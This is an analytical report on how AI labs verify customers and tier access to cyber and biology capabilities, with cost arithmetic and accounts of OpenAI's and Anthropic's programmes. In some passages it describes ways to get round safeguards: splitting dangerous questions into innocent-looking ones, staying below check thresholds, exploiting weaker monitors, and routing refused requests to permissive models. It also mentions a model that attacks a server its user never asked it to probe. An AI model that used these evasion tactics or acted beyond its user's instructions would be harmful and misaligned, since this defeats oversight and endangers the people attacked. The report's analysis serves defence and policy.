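Identity checks prevent no harm if adversaries can do just as much with a model that anyone can download. Suppose a check keeps 80% of adversaries off a lab's model. If they can still do three-quarters of the harm with an open-weight model, the check prevents only 20% of the total harm. In the worked example, this would raise the break-even harm per adversary from $400,000 to $1.6 million. If the open-weight model could replace only a tenth of the harm, the break-even harm would be about $440,000.

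Sokhansanj wants the US government's AI testing centre to find out how much of the help available from models behind identity checks is also available from open-weight models. The answer will vary by task and change with each release. Chinese models have lagged American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If so, an attacker who needs the very best model must wait for a freely available one to match it, but a free model is already good enough for a scammer to write fluent messages.

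Scientists in unsupported countries went to considerable trouble to use Claude even though Chinese open-weight models are cheap and can be used without ID, so they evidently preferred Claude for at least some of their work. One avian influenza researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of the weaker Claude models over several weeks. But the covert research platform automatically sent requests to more permissive models when Claude would refuse them. The users therefore valued Claude for ordinary tasks but could use other models for the dangerous ones that a security check is meant to stop.

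Distillers also switch to easier targets. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American lab's best model. But the American agencies say Moonshot did extract significant data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks.

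Copying also affects how well identity checks work against criminals. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot all publish open-weight models, which criminals can use without passing any check. Slowing distillation would keep these models further behind the labs' own models, so the labs' checks would stay useful for longer, but the effect will be small if distillation contributes little to the open-weight models.

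## Whether verifying once is enough

The losses described so far may look temporary, because an honest customer has to photograph a passport and take a selfie only once. *OpenAI Launches API Organization Verification for Advanced Access* puts the time at a few minutes, and five minutes spread over three years of use is about eight seconds a month. The benefit to the lab seems to last. A person's date of birth never changes, so the lab would learn almost nothing from checking the same passport again, and ordinary login security can connect the verified person to every later session.

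This is the best argument for treating an identity check as a small one-time burden. It holds only if the burden is small and one check keeps an account secure for years.

### Customers who leave at the first check

Spreading the burden of verification over time makes sense for customers who stay, but checking less often does not help the lab keep customers who leave at the first check.

Suppose 1,000 people apply, each would spend $100 a year for three years, and 10% give up at a five-minute check. The 900 who stay spend a total of 75 hours on it, worth $3,750 at $50 an hour. The lab loses $30,000 in sales to the other 100, eight times as much. Promising never to check anyone again would not recover those sales. The lab loses more from each person who gives up the longer that person would have stayed a customer, even though five minutes seems trivial compared with years of use.

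### When one check becomes several

Many customers will also face more than one check. OpenAI warns that approval for one product, organization or workspace does not necessarily apply to another. A developer who compares three labs' models may have to pass each lab's check separately.

Suppose that 10% of legitimate customers leave at the first check and 3% of those remaining leave at each of four later ones. These rates are invented, but it is reasonable to assume that people who have already passed one check are less likely to give up at the next. Out of 1,000 applicants, 900 remain after the first check, then 873, 847, 821 and finally 797:

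0.90 × 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.80

The lab keeps about 80% of its customers, compared with 90% with a single check. In total, 103 people leave because of the four later checks, slightly more than left because of the first.

The effect on revenue depends on when the later checks happen, because a customer who leaves in the fourth year has already paid for three. The next table assumes that each customer would otherwise have paid the same amount every year for five years.

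| Timing of the four later checks | Customers left after five years | Revenue kept |
|---|---|---|
| No later checks | 90% | 90% |
| All in the first month | 80% | About 80% |
| One at the start of each later year | 80% | About 85% |

A later check can also refuse someone who passed before. In August 2026, OpenAI removed some verified individuals' access to Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity work, after correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

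In *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reported passing the check on 11 August and losing access on 19 August. Another had used the programme for more than a month, reapplied as instructed, and was told that the check had failed or the account was ineligible. A third failed three times and then could not start again. OpenAI said the fault affected a limited set of users but gave no number. At the time, it allowed no retries or appeals for this check, and its support staff could not change a result. The second check was riskier for these users than the first because they had already built their work around having access.

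### Documents that stay on file

Verifying identity can also burden customers after the check is over if someone keeps a copy of their document. The copy could leak, and customers can't change their face or date of birth as they could a password.

In February 2026, security researchers found readable code on the open internet from Persona, the firm that OpenAI and Anthropic have used for identity checks. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that they had found nearly 2,500 files. The code showed that Persona's software offers 269 checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that links a person to terrorism or espionage. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, replied that clients choose which checks to use and don't necessarily use them all.

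The exposed files were source maps, which let programmers recover a readable version of the compressed code that a website sends to a browser. Harris (2026), Persona's director of security, explained in *Post-incident review* that an engineer had left them on a test site created on 4 February. The researchers published their findings on 16 February, and Persona took the site down 24 minutes after its security team learned of them. Harris wrote that the files contained no customer data, passwords or other secrets, and that nobody had gained access to the company's internal systems.

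Persona had an obvious interest in saying this, but the researchers' account is consistent with it. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, vmfunc describes the find as 53 megabytes of source code and does not list any customers' documents. So the incident exposed code, and there is no evidence that it leaked anyone's ID or selfie. The exposure may still have helped forgers a little. Harris acknowledged that Persona normally disguises this code to make its fraud detection harder to study, though he thought anyone skilled enough to exploit it could do so without the source maps.

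A 2025 breach at the chat platform Discord exposed identity documents. According to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025), an intruder broke into a customer-support contractor, 5CA, to extort a ransom. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million such photos, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*.

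The contractor had the photos because it reviewed appeals about users' ages. A lab can limit the damage from a leak by deleting each image soon after an automated check, but this does not protect a customer who later sends the same document to a support agent. Appeals make checks fairer but give more people a reason to look at IDs. Anthropic avoids making a second copy by reviewing the images on Persona's platform, but a stolen staff login could still expose them.

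The risk of a leak grows with the number of companies that keep a copy of a customer's documents and how long they keep it. If each copy had a 1% chance of leaking in a year (an invented figure), a customer with one copy on file for three years would face a risk of about 3%. With copies at five unrelated companies, the risk would be about 14%. If all five used the same verification firm, fewer companies would hold the documents, but a single breach could expose customers of all five.

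### Accounts that change hands

An identity check shows who was in front of the camera on one day. The owner may later sell or share the account, or someone may steal it. Suppose a lab has 100,000 verified accounts and 0.5% of them pass to someone else each year. After two years, people the lab never checked would hold about 1,000 accounts. Most of these people may be harmless, but by comparison, only about ten of the original applicants would have been adversaries at the rate of one in 10,000 used in the earlier worked example.

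A company can also become ineligible after it is verified, without anyone handing over a password. A start-up that passes a business check in March may have a Chinese parent company by September. It would then no longer qualify under Anthropic's ownership rule, even though its registration number is still valid and the same employee still logs in.

Checking the same person's ID again would not catch every change in who controls an account. A new selfie would probably stop a thief, who could not supply the owner's face, but an owner who had sold access could take the selfie for the buyer. A selfie also would not show that a customer had a new parent company.

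Avivah Litan, a Gartner analyst, told IT Brew that criminals get into a machine that is logging in and hijack the credential. She wanted companies to watch each account's behavior for anomalies. To do this, a lab needs records of each account's activity. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI models in use, distinguishes full KYC from a simpler arrangement in which a provider verifies each API customer and keeps request logs traceable to them.

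Providers may delete those logs long before the account closes. According to the paper, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and the standard period on Google's cloud platform, Vertex AI, is 90 days. If an owner sold an account in January and OpenAI became suspicious in April, the default logs would no longer show what the account had been doing before the sale. Some OpenAI customers can also choose to have none of their data retained. This protects honest customers' secrets but makes it harder to notice that someone else has taken over an account.

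### How many accounts one ID can open

OpenAI has tried to limit how many accounts one person can verify and pass on. When it introduced its check in April 2025, each ID could verify one organization every 90 days. OpenAI now lets an individual verify only one account or organization, and warns that trying to verify more may lead to blocked access.

The 90-day rule only slowed resellers down. One ID could verify an organization every 90 days, or about four a year, so a reseller with 50 willing helpers could obtain about 200 verified organizations a year. Under the current rule, the same helpers could verify only 50 accounts in total, and the reseller would have to recruit new people to get more.

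Limiting each person to verifying one organization burdens honest people with several roles. Under the old rule, a freelance programmer with three clients could have verified all three organizations within about six months. Now the programmer can verify only one, and the other two clients must find someone else to do it. Even the old 90-day limit caused trouble. In *O3 requires org verification for Tier 5 orgs which is broken*, a user who had verified his personal account first found that he could not verify his business, the account that mattered. Someone replied that he would need to use another ID or wait 90 days.

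OpenAI may accept this drawback because it wants each developer to represent only one customer. Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* suggested that tying developers to a single organization would help OpenAI vet those organizations. But a limit on verification applies only when someone opens an account. It makes verified accounts scarcer but doesn't show the lab who uses them afterwards.

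### A physical key for advanced cyber access

For its cybersecurity programme, OpenAI has added a stronger check at login. It requires individuals to use a passkey, which replaces the password with a pair of linked cryptographic keys. The user's device holds the private key and OpenAI holds the matching public one. At each login:

1. OpenAI's server sends the device a new random message.
2. The device signs the message with the private key.
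3. The server uses the public key to confirm the signature.

The private key never travels over the internet, so a fake login page can't capture it.

A passkey can be software that a password manager copies to all of a user's devices, which is convenient but also lets the user share a copy. A hardware passkey can't be copied off the small physical key that holds it. A stolen password is useless without that key, and sharing an account is awkward because the key can only be in one place at a time. The owner could still mail the key to a buyer, or log in and pass along other people's requests.

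OpenAI required individuals with access to its most capable and permissive cyber models to turn on stronger login protection from 1 June, according to its *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (April 2026). Software passkeys were enough at first. The company then announced that individual members would need a hardware-backed passkey from 1 September, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. People who did not comply would keep ChatGPT but return to the standard level of model access.

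OpenAI extended the rule's deadline for existing individual users from 1 September to 1 October, although Yubico (2026), which sells a bundle of keys with OpenAI, announced on 1 September that the rule had taken effect for all members. Organizations follow a separate process.

Before individual applicants can show their ID, OpenAI asks them to have a paid plan, register two secure ways to sign in (including a hardware key), and save a set of recovery keys. Passing the ID check does not guarantee approval. An applicant may therefore have to buy a hardware key before learning whether OpenAI will admit them.

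Losing the hardware key can be a much bigger problem than buying it. With the stronger protection on, OpenAI no longer lets a user recover an account by email or text message. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, someone who has lost every way to sign in must enter a recovery key and wait 48 hours. If the recovery keys are gone too, the user may lose the account permanently. And if an account no longer has a qualifying hardware key, its owner can lose access to the cyber programme and have to verify their identity again, even though the login rule was meant to preserve the original check.

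Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* adds that people with limited vision or dexterity may struggle with physical keys, and that the keys may be unavailable in some countries. It also says that a security team could not run an automated scan overnight if every API request needed someone to touch a key, but that if one login covered many requests, a thief could steal the session after the user had logged in. OpenAI reduces that risk by making sessions shorter, so users must sign in more often.

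These burdens may be reasonable for a professional whose account can help find ways to break into other people's software, but they would probably drive away many people who only wanted help with an email.

### What banks do after the first check

Banks have long dealt with customers who change after signing up. Until this year, US rules made them repeat part of their checks every time a company opened a new account, even if it had opened another the same day. The bank had to identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of the company, along with one person who ran it. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents banks, complained in 2020 that the repeated work was extremely burdensome and did not appear to bring any corresponding benefit.

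With FinCEN's *Exceptive Relief from Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026), the Treasury bureau dropped the requirement in February. A bank must now check a company's owners only:

- when the company opens its first account
- when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information
- when the bank's own procedures for managing risk call for it

When a bank's risk procedures prompt the check, the customer can often just confirm, aloud or in writing, that the earlier details are still correct. The bank keeps a record of the answer. If the customer can't confirm them, the bank has to identify and verify the owners again.

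The relief supports part of the argument for checking once. A furniture importer that opens a current account and then a savings account a week later no longer has to prove twice who owns the firm. But banks must still monitor transactions, report suspicious ones and update customer information according to risk. If the importer's bank learns that a foreign investor has bought the firm, it can't rely on the ownership information it collected before the sale.

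FinCEN's change is weak evidence that repeated checks catch nothing. The agency acknowledged that such checks may produce useful information, but gave no figures for how many hidden changes of ownership the old rule had uncovered. It also justified the relief partly by citing President Trump's order to reduce the cost of regulation.

Like a bank, an AI lab could check a company once for all its products and check again only when something has changed. This would remove much of the burden of repeated checks, but it works only if the lab can see signs of change. A bank sees its customers' payments, while a lab may see little or nothing of a customer who comes through a cloud company. Without similar monitoring, the lab's system would be much weaker than a bank's.

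### Ways to avoid repeating the whole check

Labs have several alternatives to asking every customer for a passport again. The readiness column describes the situation in late 2026.

| Remedy | Burden | Protection | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-check after a warning sign | None for most customers, an ID and selfie for those flagged | Good against theft, weak if the original owner cooperates | Already in use |
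| Hardware key at login | Buying and guarding a key, with a risk of losing the account | Good against stolen passwords and mass sharing, none against a change of company ownership | Required of individuals in OpenAI's cyber programme |
| Reusable credential | One full check for several services | No better than the original check | On sale, but only useful where labs accept it |
| Proof of one fact | Small for people with a suitable digital ID | Covers only the fact in question | Used for some age checks, but not accepted in OpenAI's or Anthropic's identity checks |

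#### Re-checks after a warning sign

A lab can wait to verify a user again until it has evidence that something has changed, such as a login from a barred country or a sudden jump in use. Didit, a company that sells identity checks, recommends using the lab's own traffic data to decide whom to check. It argues that a developer who makes 200 requests to a public model with a $5 spending limit can't copy much of the model, whoever they are. Didit has a product to sell, but its advice would mean fewer checks than a rule covering everyone.

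A lab can lose far fewer customers if it rechecks only some of them. In the earlier example, rechecking everyone four times reduced the number of customers from 900 to 797. If the lab rechecked only the same 5% each time, about 895 would remain.

The break-even rule shows whether the extra security is worth this loss. In the earlier worked example, the first check prevented 50% of the harm. If four more checks on everyone raised that share to 60%, they would be worthwhile only if the average adversary would do more than about $3.8 million of harm. If checking only the flagged 5% achieved half of this improvement, the threshold would be about $380,000, which is lower than the $640,000 needed to justify the first check.

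This result depends on how good the warning signs are. If customers were flagged at random, checking 5% of them would achieve far less than half of the improvement. A careful distiller might also behave normally enough to avoid being flagged, and an honest customer who travels a lot might be flagged repeatedly.

#### Login keys without the hardware

Forrester suggests that software passkeys combined with continuous checks of the context, such as whether a login looks unusual, could be more convenient than physical keys. Users who lost a phone could recover their passkey from their password manager. But a passkey that is easy to copy is also easier to share, so this approach suits accounts where theft is the main worry better than accounts that people want to resell.

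#### Credentials that work at several services

A reusable credential lets a customer prove their identity to one organization and show the result to others. Didit claims that a developer already verified on its network can pass a new service's check without verifying again. This would help a developer who wants to compare three labs in an afternoon.

Each lab would have to trust the earlier check, however, and someone whose forged passport fooled one verifier could then open accounts at every lab that accepted the result. Labs would also have to agree on what the credential proves, since Anthropic cares about ownership in cases where OpenAI may not. Anthropic also says verification data stays between the user, the company and its fraud-prevention partners, except where the law requires disclosure, so it would presumably need the user's consent before telling another lab that they had passed.

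#### Proofs that reveal one fact

A lab can check whether someone lives in a supported country without collecting a picture of their passport. In one common design, a government issues a digital ID to the customer's phone. The ID contains a list of scrambled codes, one for each fact about the customer, and the government signs the whole list. To prove one fact, the phone reveals that fact and the random value used to scramble it, but keeps the other facts hidden. The lab scrambles the revealed fact and value together again and checks that the result matches a code on the signed list.

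Pornhub's visitors in Louisiana could already use a state-approved digital wallet to prove they were over 18 without revealing anything else. OpenAI and Anthropic refuse digital driver's licences in their identity checks, so their customers could not use such a proof even if their government offered one. A signature that software can verify is much harder to forge than a picture, which someone might edit to fool a camera.

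Song, Persona's chief executive, said that if Persona briefly has to know who someone is, it ideally should not know what they are doing, according to Biometric Update's *Persona pushes back against fears its age assurance tech isn’t secure*. With that separation, a leak at Persona would reveal less about how people use AI.

A ban is harder to enforce when a proof reveals less about the customer. If she proves only that she lives in France, the lab can't tell whether it banned her last month. Her digital ID could give each lab a different permanent code, so that a lab would recognize her if she returned but could not learn her name or compare records with another lab. She could still move or lend someone her phone, so a proof of residence would need an expiry date and a secure login to go with it.

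## How labs decide which models and users to check

A lab that decides to check customers still has to choose which ones. It has four main options:

- check everyone who signs up
- check accounts that look suspicious
- check people who want certain abilities
- admit only partners it has picked

Checking everyone can catch a careful adversary who shows no warning signs, but it also burdens every honest customer. Checking only users who seem suspicious spares most honest customers, but an attacker may get what he wants before the lab notices anything wrong. Requiring checks only for risky capabilities burdens only the people who want to use them. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, would have to show ID, while a novelist using the same model would not. Limiting access to chosen partners gives the lab the most control, but it excludes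 many people who could have passed any check.

OpenAI and Anthropic both sometimes check ordinary accounts, and both require a separate application for access to their models' riskiest cybersecurity and biology abilities. For several months in 2026, Anthropic also offered its strongest model only to partners it had picked.

### The same request from different people

A security engineer and a thief can both ask a model to find the weaknesses in a piece of software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) uses a similar example to explain why filters interfere with legitimate work. If the lab verifies that the engineer works for the company that wrote the software, it can help her and still refuse a stranger. Labs can therefore use verification to relax a model's refusals for some users, as well as to restrict access for others.

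*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* describes how attackers exploit filters that have no information about the user. They split an obviously dangerous question into a series of ordinary ones, each of which a student might ask. A filter strict enough to block these questions would also block them for students.

The paper proposes sorting a model's answers into categories and attaching a credential to each. In its example from pathogen research, basic knowledge stays open to everyone, gene-editing protocols require an ID check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. As the model produces an answer, software identifies the category and checks whether the user holds the right credential. A user without it gets a refusal that names the missing credential. If the classification is uncertain, the lab can let the model answer but keep more detailed records.

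An ID check costs less than $2 per user, and even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. But the share of users affected could be much higher. If pathogen questions were spread evenly, someone who asked 100 questions would have a 57% chance of having to verify. In reality, such questions probably come mostly from biologists and students, who would need to verify only once.

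The paper lists several weaknesses in its approach. Nobody had tested its methods for sorting answers by risk, and monitoring software is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, which attackers can exploit. Some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of pieces that honest researchers need. Researchers in some countries may be unable to get the required certificate, and a system that links real names to sensitive questions creates records that someone could leak or use for surveillance. Attackers may also adapt to the rules, as Google DeepMind warned, for instance by keeping every question just below the level that triggers a check.

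### OpenAI's cyber tiers

When OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity to get fewer refusals, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

In April, OpenAI began expanding its trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (OpenAI, 2026) announced extra tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves. The highest tiers gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model trained to refuse fewer security requests. It could also be used to check compiled programs for malware without their source code.

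OpenAI reorganized the tiers again in August. Daybreak Blue relaxes the safeguards on some general models for defensive work, such as analysing malware or testing a fix. Daybreak Red adds specialized models for people whose job is to attack systems with the owner's permission.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of requests for advanced attack techniques, such as getting around a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red users can reach, completed 95.0%. The test shows that passing the checks for Blue gives a person almost none of the model's offensive abilities. It doesn't show how useful Blue is to defenders, because OpenAI chose requests that Blue isn't meant to serve.

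After an organization is approved, an administrator must still enable Daybreak for particular employees or projects, and on newer models the user must also switch it on for each request. Someone who steals the password of an employee without Daybreak access, such as a salesperson, should therefore not get the extra abilities. An organization in Red needs another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, and its API requests must come from an approved internet address.

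OpenAI has also become stricter about who can join. In August it described both tiers as available to approved individuals and organizations. Now individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as an exception. Blue has become less useful as models have improved, because its users get standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI says it is working to extend reduced refusals on Astra to Blue customers.

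### Anthropic's partners and tiers

Anthropic began with a much smaller group. In April, its *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that Claude Mythos Preview would go to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. They would use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

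Anthropic's reason was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

By June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any new partner's software could be catastrophic, and for most of them could affect more than 100 million people. In the same announcement, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organizations and people would eventually need such abilities, but said it could not release them generally because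 neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had developed strong enough safeguards.

In October Anthropic opened applications for three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

| Tier | Main use | Who can apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
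| Red Team Access | Authorized attacks on an organization's systems | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks, though reviews are running late |
| Specialized Access | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 | None |

Existing Glasswing members moved to Specialized Access. New applicants for that tier have to show that they are authorized to test such systems and explain what Red Team Access doesn't let them do. Anthropic and the US government review the applications together.

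Anthropic now offers the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and to vetted users as Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the safeguards lowered Fable's score very little on one test of scientific work, where it scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%.

### Access for biologists

Access for biology works similarly but depends more on the applicant's institution. OpenAI has one route for organizations that want to use its general models for biological research and another for GPT-Rosalind, its specialized life sciences model. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* says applicants must describe their organization and what they plan to do. GPT-Rosalind has two tiers with different safeguards, and *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic labs at American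 universities.

OpenAI also describes a special access programme for selected institutions that already have service agreements with it. In *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, it concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

Anthropic has restricted the use of its models for biology, even by paying customers with ordinary research jobs. In August 2026 it said that Fable would keep blocking professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields would have to use Anthropic's less capable Opus models. It was also setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos, and had just enrolled the first participants. Life scientists can now apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

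The next table compares the arrangements in late 2026.

| Company and field | Open to ordinary customers | Open to vetted applicants | Hardest to get | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | General models with standard safeguards | Daybreak Blue, with fewer refusals on some general models | Daybreak Red, then separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | The same request can help a defender or an attacker |
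| Anthropic, cybersecurity | Fable and other general models with standard safeguards | Defense Access and Red Team Access, both including Mythos | Specialized Access | Mythos could help someone carry out cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, biology | General models with standard safeguards | General models for approved biological research | GPT-Rosalind | Someone could use the models for harmful biological work |
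| Anthropic, biology | Fable and other general models with standard safeguards | Mythos 5.2 for vetted life scientists | No higher tier listed | Mythos could help someone make a dangerous weapon |

### Restricting the safeguards instead of the model

Labs measure how dangerous a model could be before they release it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, has "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated Critical. According to Axios, such a model may be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

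OpenAI's rating of a model doesn't determine who can use it. OpenAI rated both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber High, but sold Sol to the public and kept Cyber for Red users. Astra has a higher rating than either, yet OpenAI planned to offer it to ordinary subscribers. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* points out that the framework covers how capable a model is, not who may use it. The article appeared in August, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber three days after delaying Astra.

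The labs mostly restrict models whose safeguards have been loosened. This is much better for growth than restricting the model itself, because a lab can sell its newest model to a hundred million people for everyday tasks and check only the security professionals. The arrangement depends on the safeguards, because if an attacker can get Fable to do what Mythos does, checking who uses Mythos protects very little. Anthropic's decision to keep Mythos Preview from the public fits this reasoning, since Anthropic had no safeguards it trusted at that point.

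Vetting users also doesn't address misalignment, in which a model does something its user didn't want. OpenAI acknowledges that models with reduced safeguards are riskier because of misalignment as well as misuse. For example, an honest, vetted tester could ask a model to probe one server and find that it had attacked another. OpenAI therefore advises Daybreak customers to run the models in isolated environments and have a second system review risky actions.

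### What a restricted tier does to the break-even rule

A check on a restricted tier can be easier to justify than a check at ordinary sign-up. Suppose, with invented figures, that one applicant in 1,000 is an adversary, the check prevents half of the harm, 2% of legitimate applicants give up, a customer is worth $3,000 and a check costs $2. The lab then loses about $62 per applicant, including $60 in lost sales. By the break-even rule, the check is worth making if the average adversary would do more than about $124,000 of harm, compared with $640,000 for ordinary sign-up.

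Most of the difference comes from the number of adversaries. An attacker has more reason than most people to ask for a model that writes attack code, so the example has ten times as many adversaries per applicant, which alone would cut the figure to $64,000. Each customer is also worth ten times as much, but only a fifth as many give up, because professionals who need the tool will look for their passports. The expected loss in sales per applicant therefore doubles, which raises the figure to about $124,000. The harm is probably greater too, since a model without its usual safeguards can help an attacker more.

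The $2 fee is too low for the stricter tiers, where someone has to read test reports and look up certificates. If each application took $500 of staff time, the break-even harm would rise to about $1.1 million. This cost is one reason to automate the lower tiers and save human reviewers for the top ones.

A lab can use the same rule to decide whether to admit only a few partners. Suppose this turned away 95% of legitimate applicants and prevented 95% of the harm, using the $2 fee and the other figures as before. The lab would lose about $2,800 more per applicant than with the ordinary check. The restriction would be worth that loss only if the average adversary would otherwise do more than about $6.2 million of harm. That is far more than most criminals could do with a chatbot, but plausible with a model that can break into any major operating system.

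The case for limiting access to such a small group also weakens with time. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. Once those models are available, shutting out honest defenders may leave them with weaker tools than their attackers have.

### How much weight the labs give to adoption

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they want wide access. OpenAI wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It promised "clear, objective criteria", such as identity checks, and more automation over time. In its cybersecurity plan, OpenAI added that vetting and monitoring should become stricter as a model becomes more powerful or permissive. Anthropic says it aims to give defenders advanced abilities as widely as it responsibly can.

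In April, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled access very differently. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's expansion with Anthropic's rollout to about 40 organizations. By late 2026 the two programmes looked alike. Both let individuals apply for a defensive tier and reserve offensive work for organizations. Anthropic had widened access, while OpenAI had added restrictions at the top tier as its models became more capable. This suggests that the companies' philosophies matter less than the April announcements implied, and that access rules depend in large part on what the model can do.

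Neither company says it chose its policy to attract customers, but each policy could help do that. Automated checks suit a company that wants to serve a great many people cheaply. Limiting access to a few well-known partners makes a model look valuable and makes it harder for rivals to copy. These are inferences from what the companies stood to gain, and the security reasons they gave could be sincere even if they also suit their business.

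Labs have given up some business to control how their models are used. Anthropic doesn't yet let customers in its cyber programme build products in which the public can prompt the model, so a start-up that wants to sell a security chatbot based on Mythos has to wait, and Anthropic forgoes the revenue. The programme also requires customers to let Anthropic keep data for monitoring, unless they have an exemption. Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of safety warnings, so only customers with an exemption can join there. Anthropic has accepted having fewer customers on a major cloud platform so that it can detect misuse. OpenAI likewise forbids customers from passing Daybreak on to their own users, and it warns that buying a contract does not guarantee access.

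Other choices favour growth. In August Anthropic changed the filters that made Fable hand biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced these handovers by about 85%, mostly helping people with everyday questions, such as what a blood test meant. The change seems sensible if the old filters caught mostly harmless questions, but the 85% figure doesn't show how many dangerous questions the new filters miss.

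Anthropic has also cut the price for vetted users. Once partners had used their free credits, Mythos Preview cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 and $40, about two-thirds less. The lower price suggests that Anthropic wants people who pass its checks to use Mythos heavily, though the model may simply have become cheaper to run.

### Whether tiers favour large firms

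Glasswing's launch partners included several of the world's most valuable companies, and they got free use of a model that their smaller competitors could not buy. A security company with Mythos can offer its clients a better service than one without it. If a lab always admits the largest companies first, its safety policy could gradually entrench their market position.

Anthropic's choice has a good security reason. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing. If a lab can safely admit only 50 organizations, it should probably start with the ones whose software the most people use. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organizations and let open-source maintainers apply for access. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) describes the company's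 first participants as ranging from open-source teams to very large enterprises.

This reasoning is weaker for the tiers that came later, which admit anyone who qualifies. Here the disadvantage for small firms comes from the evidence they need. A penetration-testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access with any one of several recognized credentials, such as full membership of FIRST, an international association of security teams. A smaller firm without such a credential needs all of the following:

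- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a recent contract, test report or client reference, with confidential details removed

The second route helps small firms, since a firm of two people can qualify, but it excludes a skilled tester who works alone or a firm that opened six months ago. Both can still apply for Defense Access, which covers malware analysis but not the attacks that clients pay them to simulate. Even for defensive work, a security firm needs separate approval before it can use Claude on a client's behalf.

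Security requirements also weigh more heavily on small teams. Red Team Access requires background checks, devices that the organization controls, and limits on outgoing network traffic. If setup costs $20,000 (an invented figure), a team of 75 pays about $270 per person, while a team of two pays $10,000 per person. The requirements are hard to drop because a small firm with poor security would be an attractive target for anyone trying to steal its access.

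Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* proposes a partial solution, putting Mythos inside security tools that hospitals and utilities already use. A hospital with one overworked IT manager could then benefit without applying for access. Small security firms would benefit less, because they would still need their own approval or have to depend on a competitor's product.

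The problem is probably worse in biology, where OpenAI's two main access routes are both for organizations. A researcher at a university in Nairobi can't use the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind, which covers only American universities, and would have to persuade her institution to apply through another route. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* recommends that labs review such people by hand until a suitable credential exists in their country. This would cost more per applicant, but few applicants would need it.

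### Unclear criteria and appeals

Applicants can find out what to submit more easily than how a lab will judge it. Anthropic gives a detailed list of evidence for Red Team Access but warns that matching the list doesn't guarantee approval. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* included broader grounds for rejecting an organization, such as the legal environment it operates in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. A security firm in Hong Kong could reasonably guess that the risk of being compelled to hand over access would count against it, but it couldn't tell whether better evidence would help.

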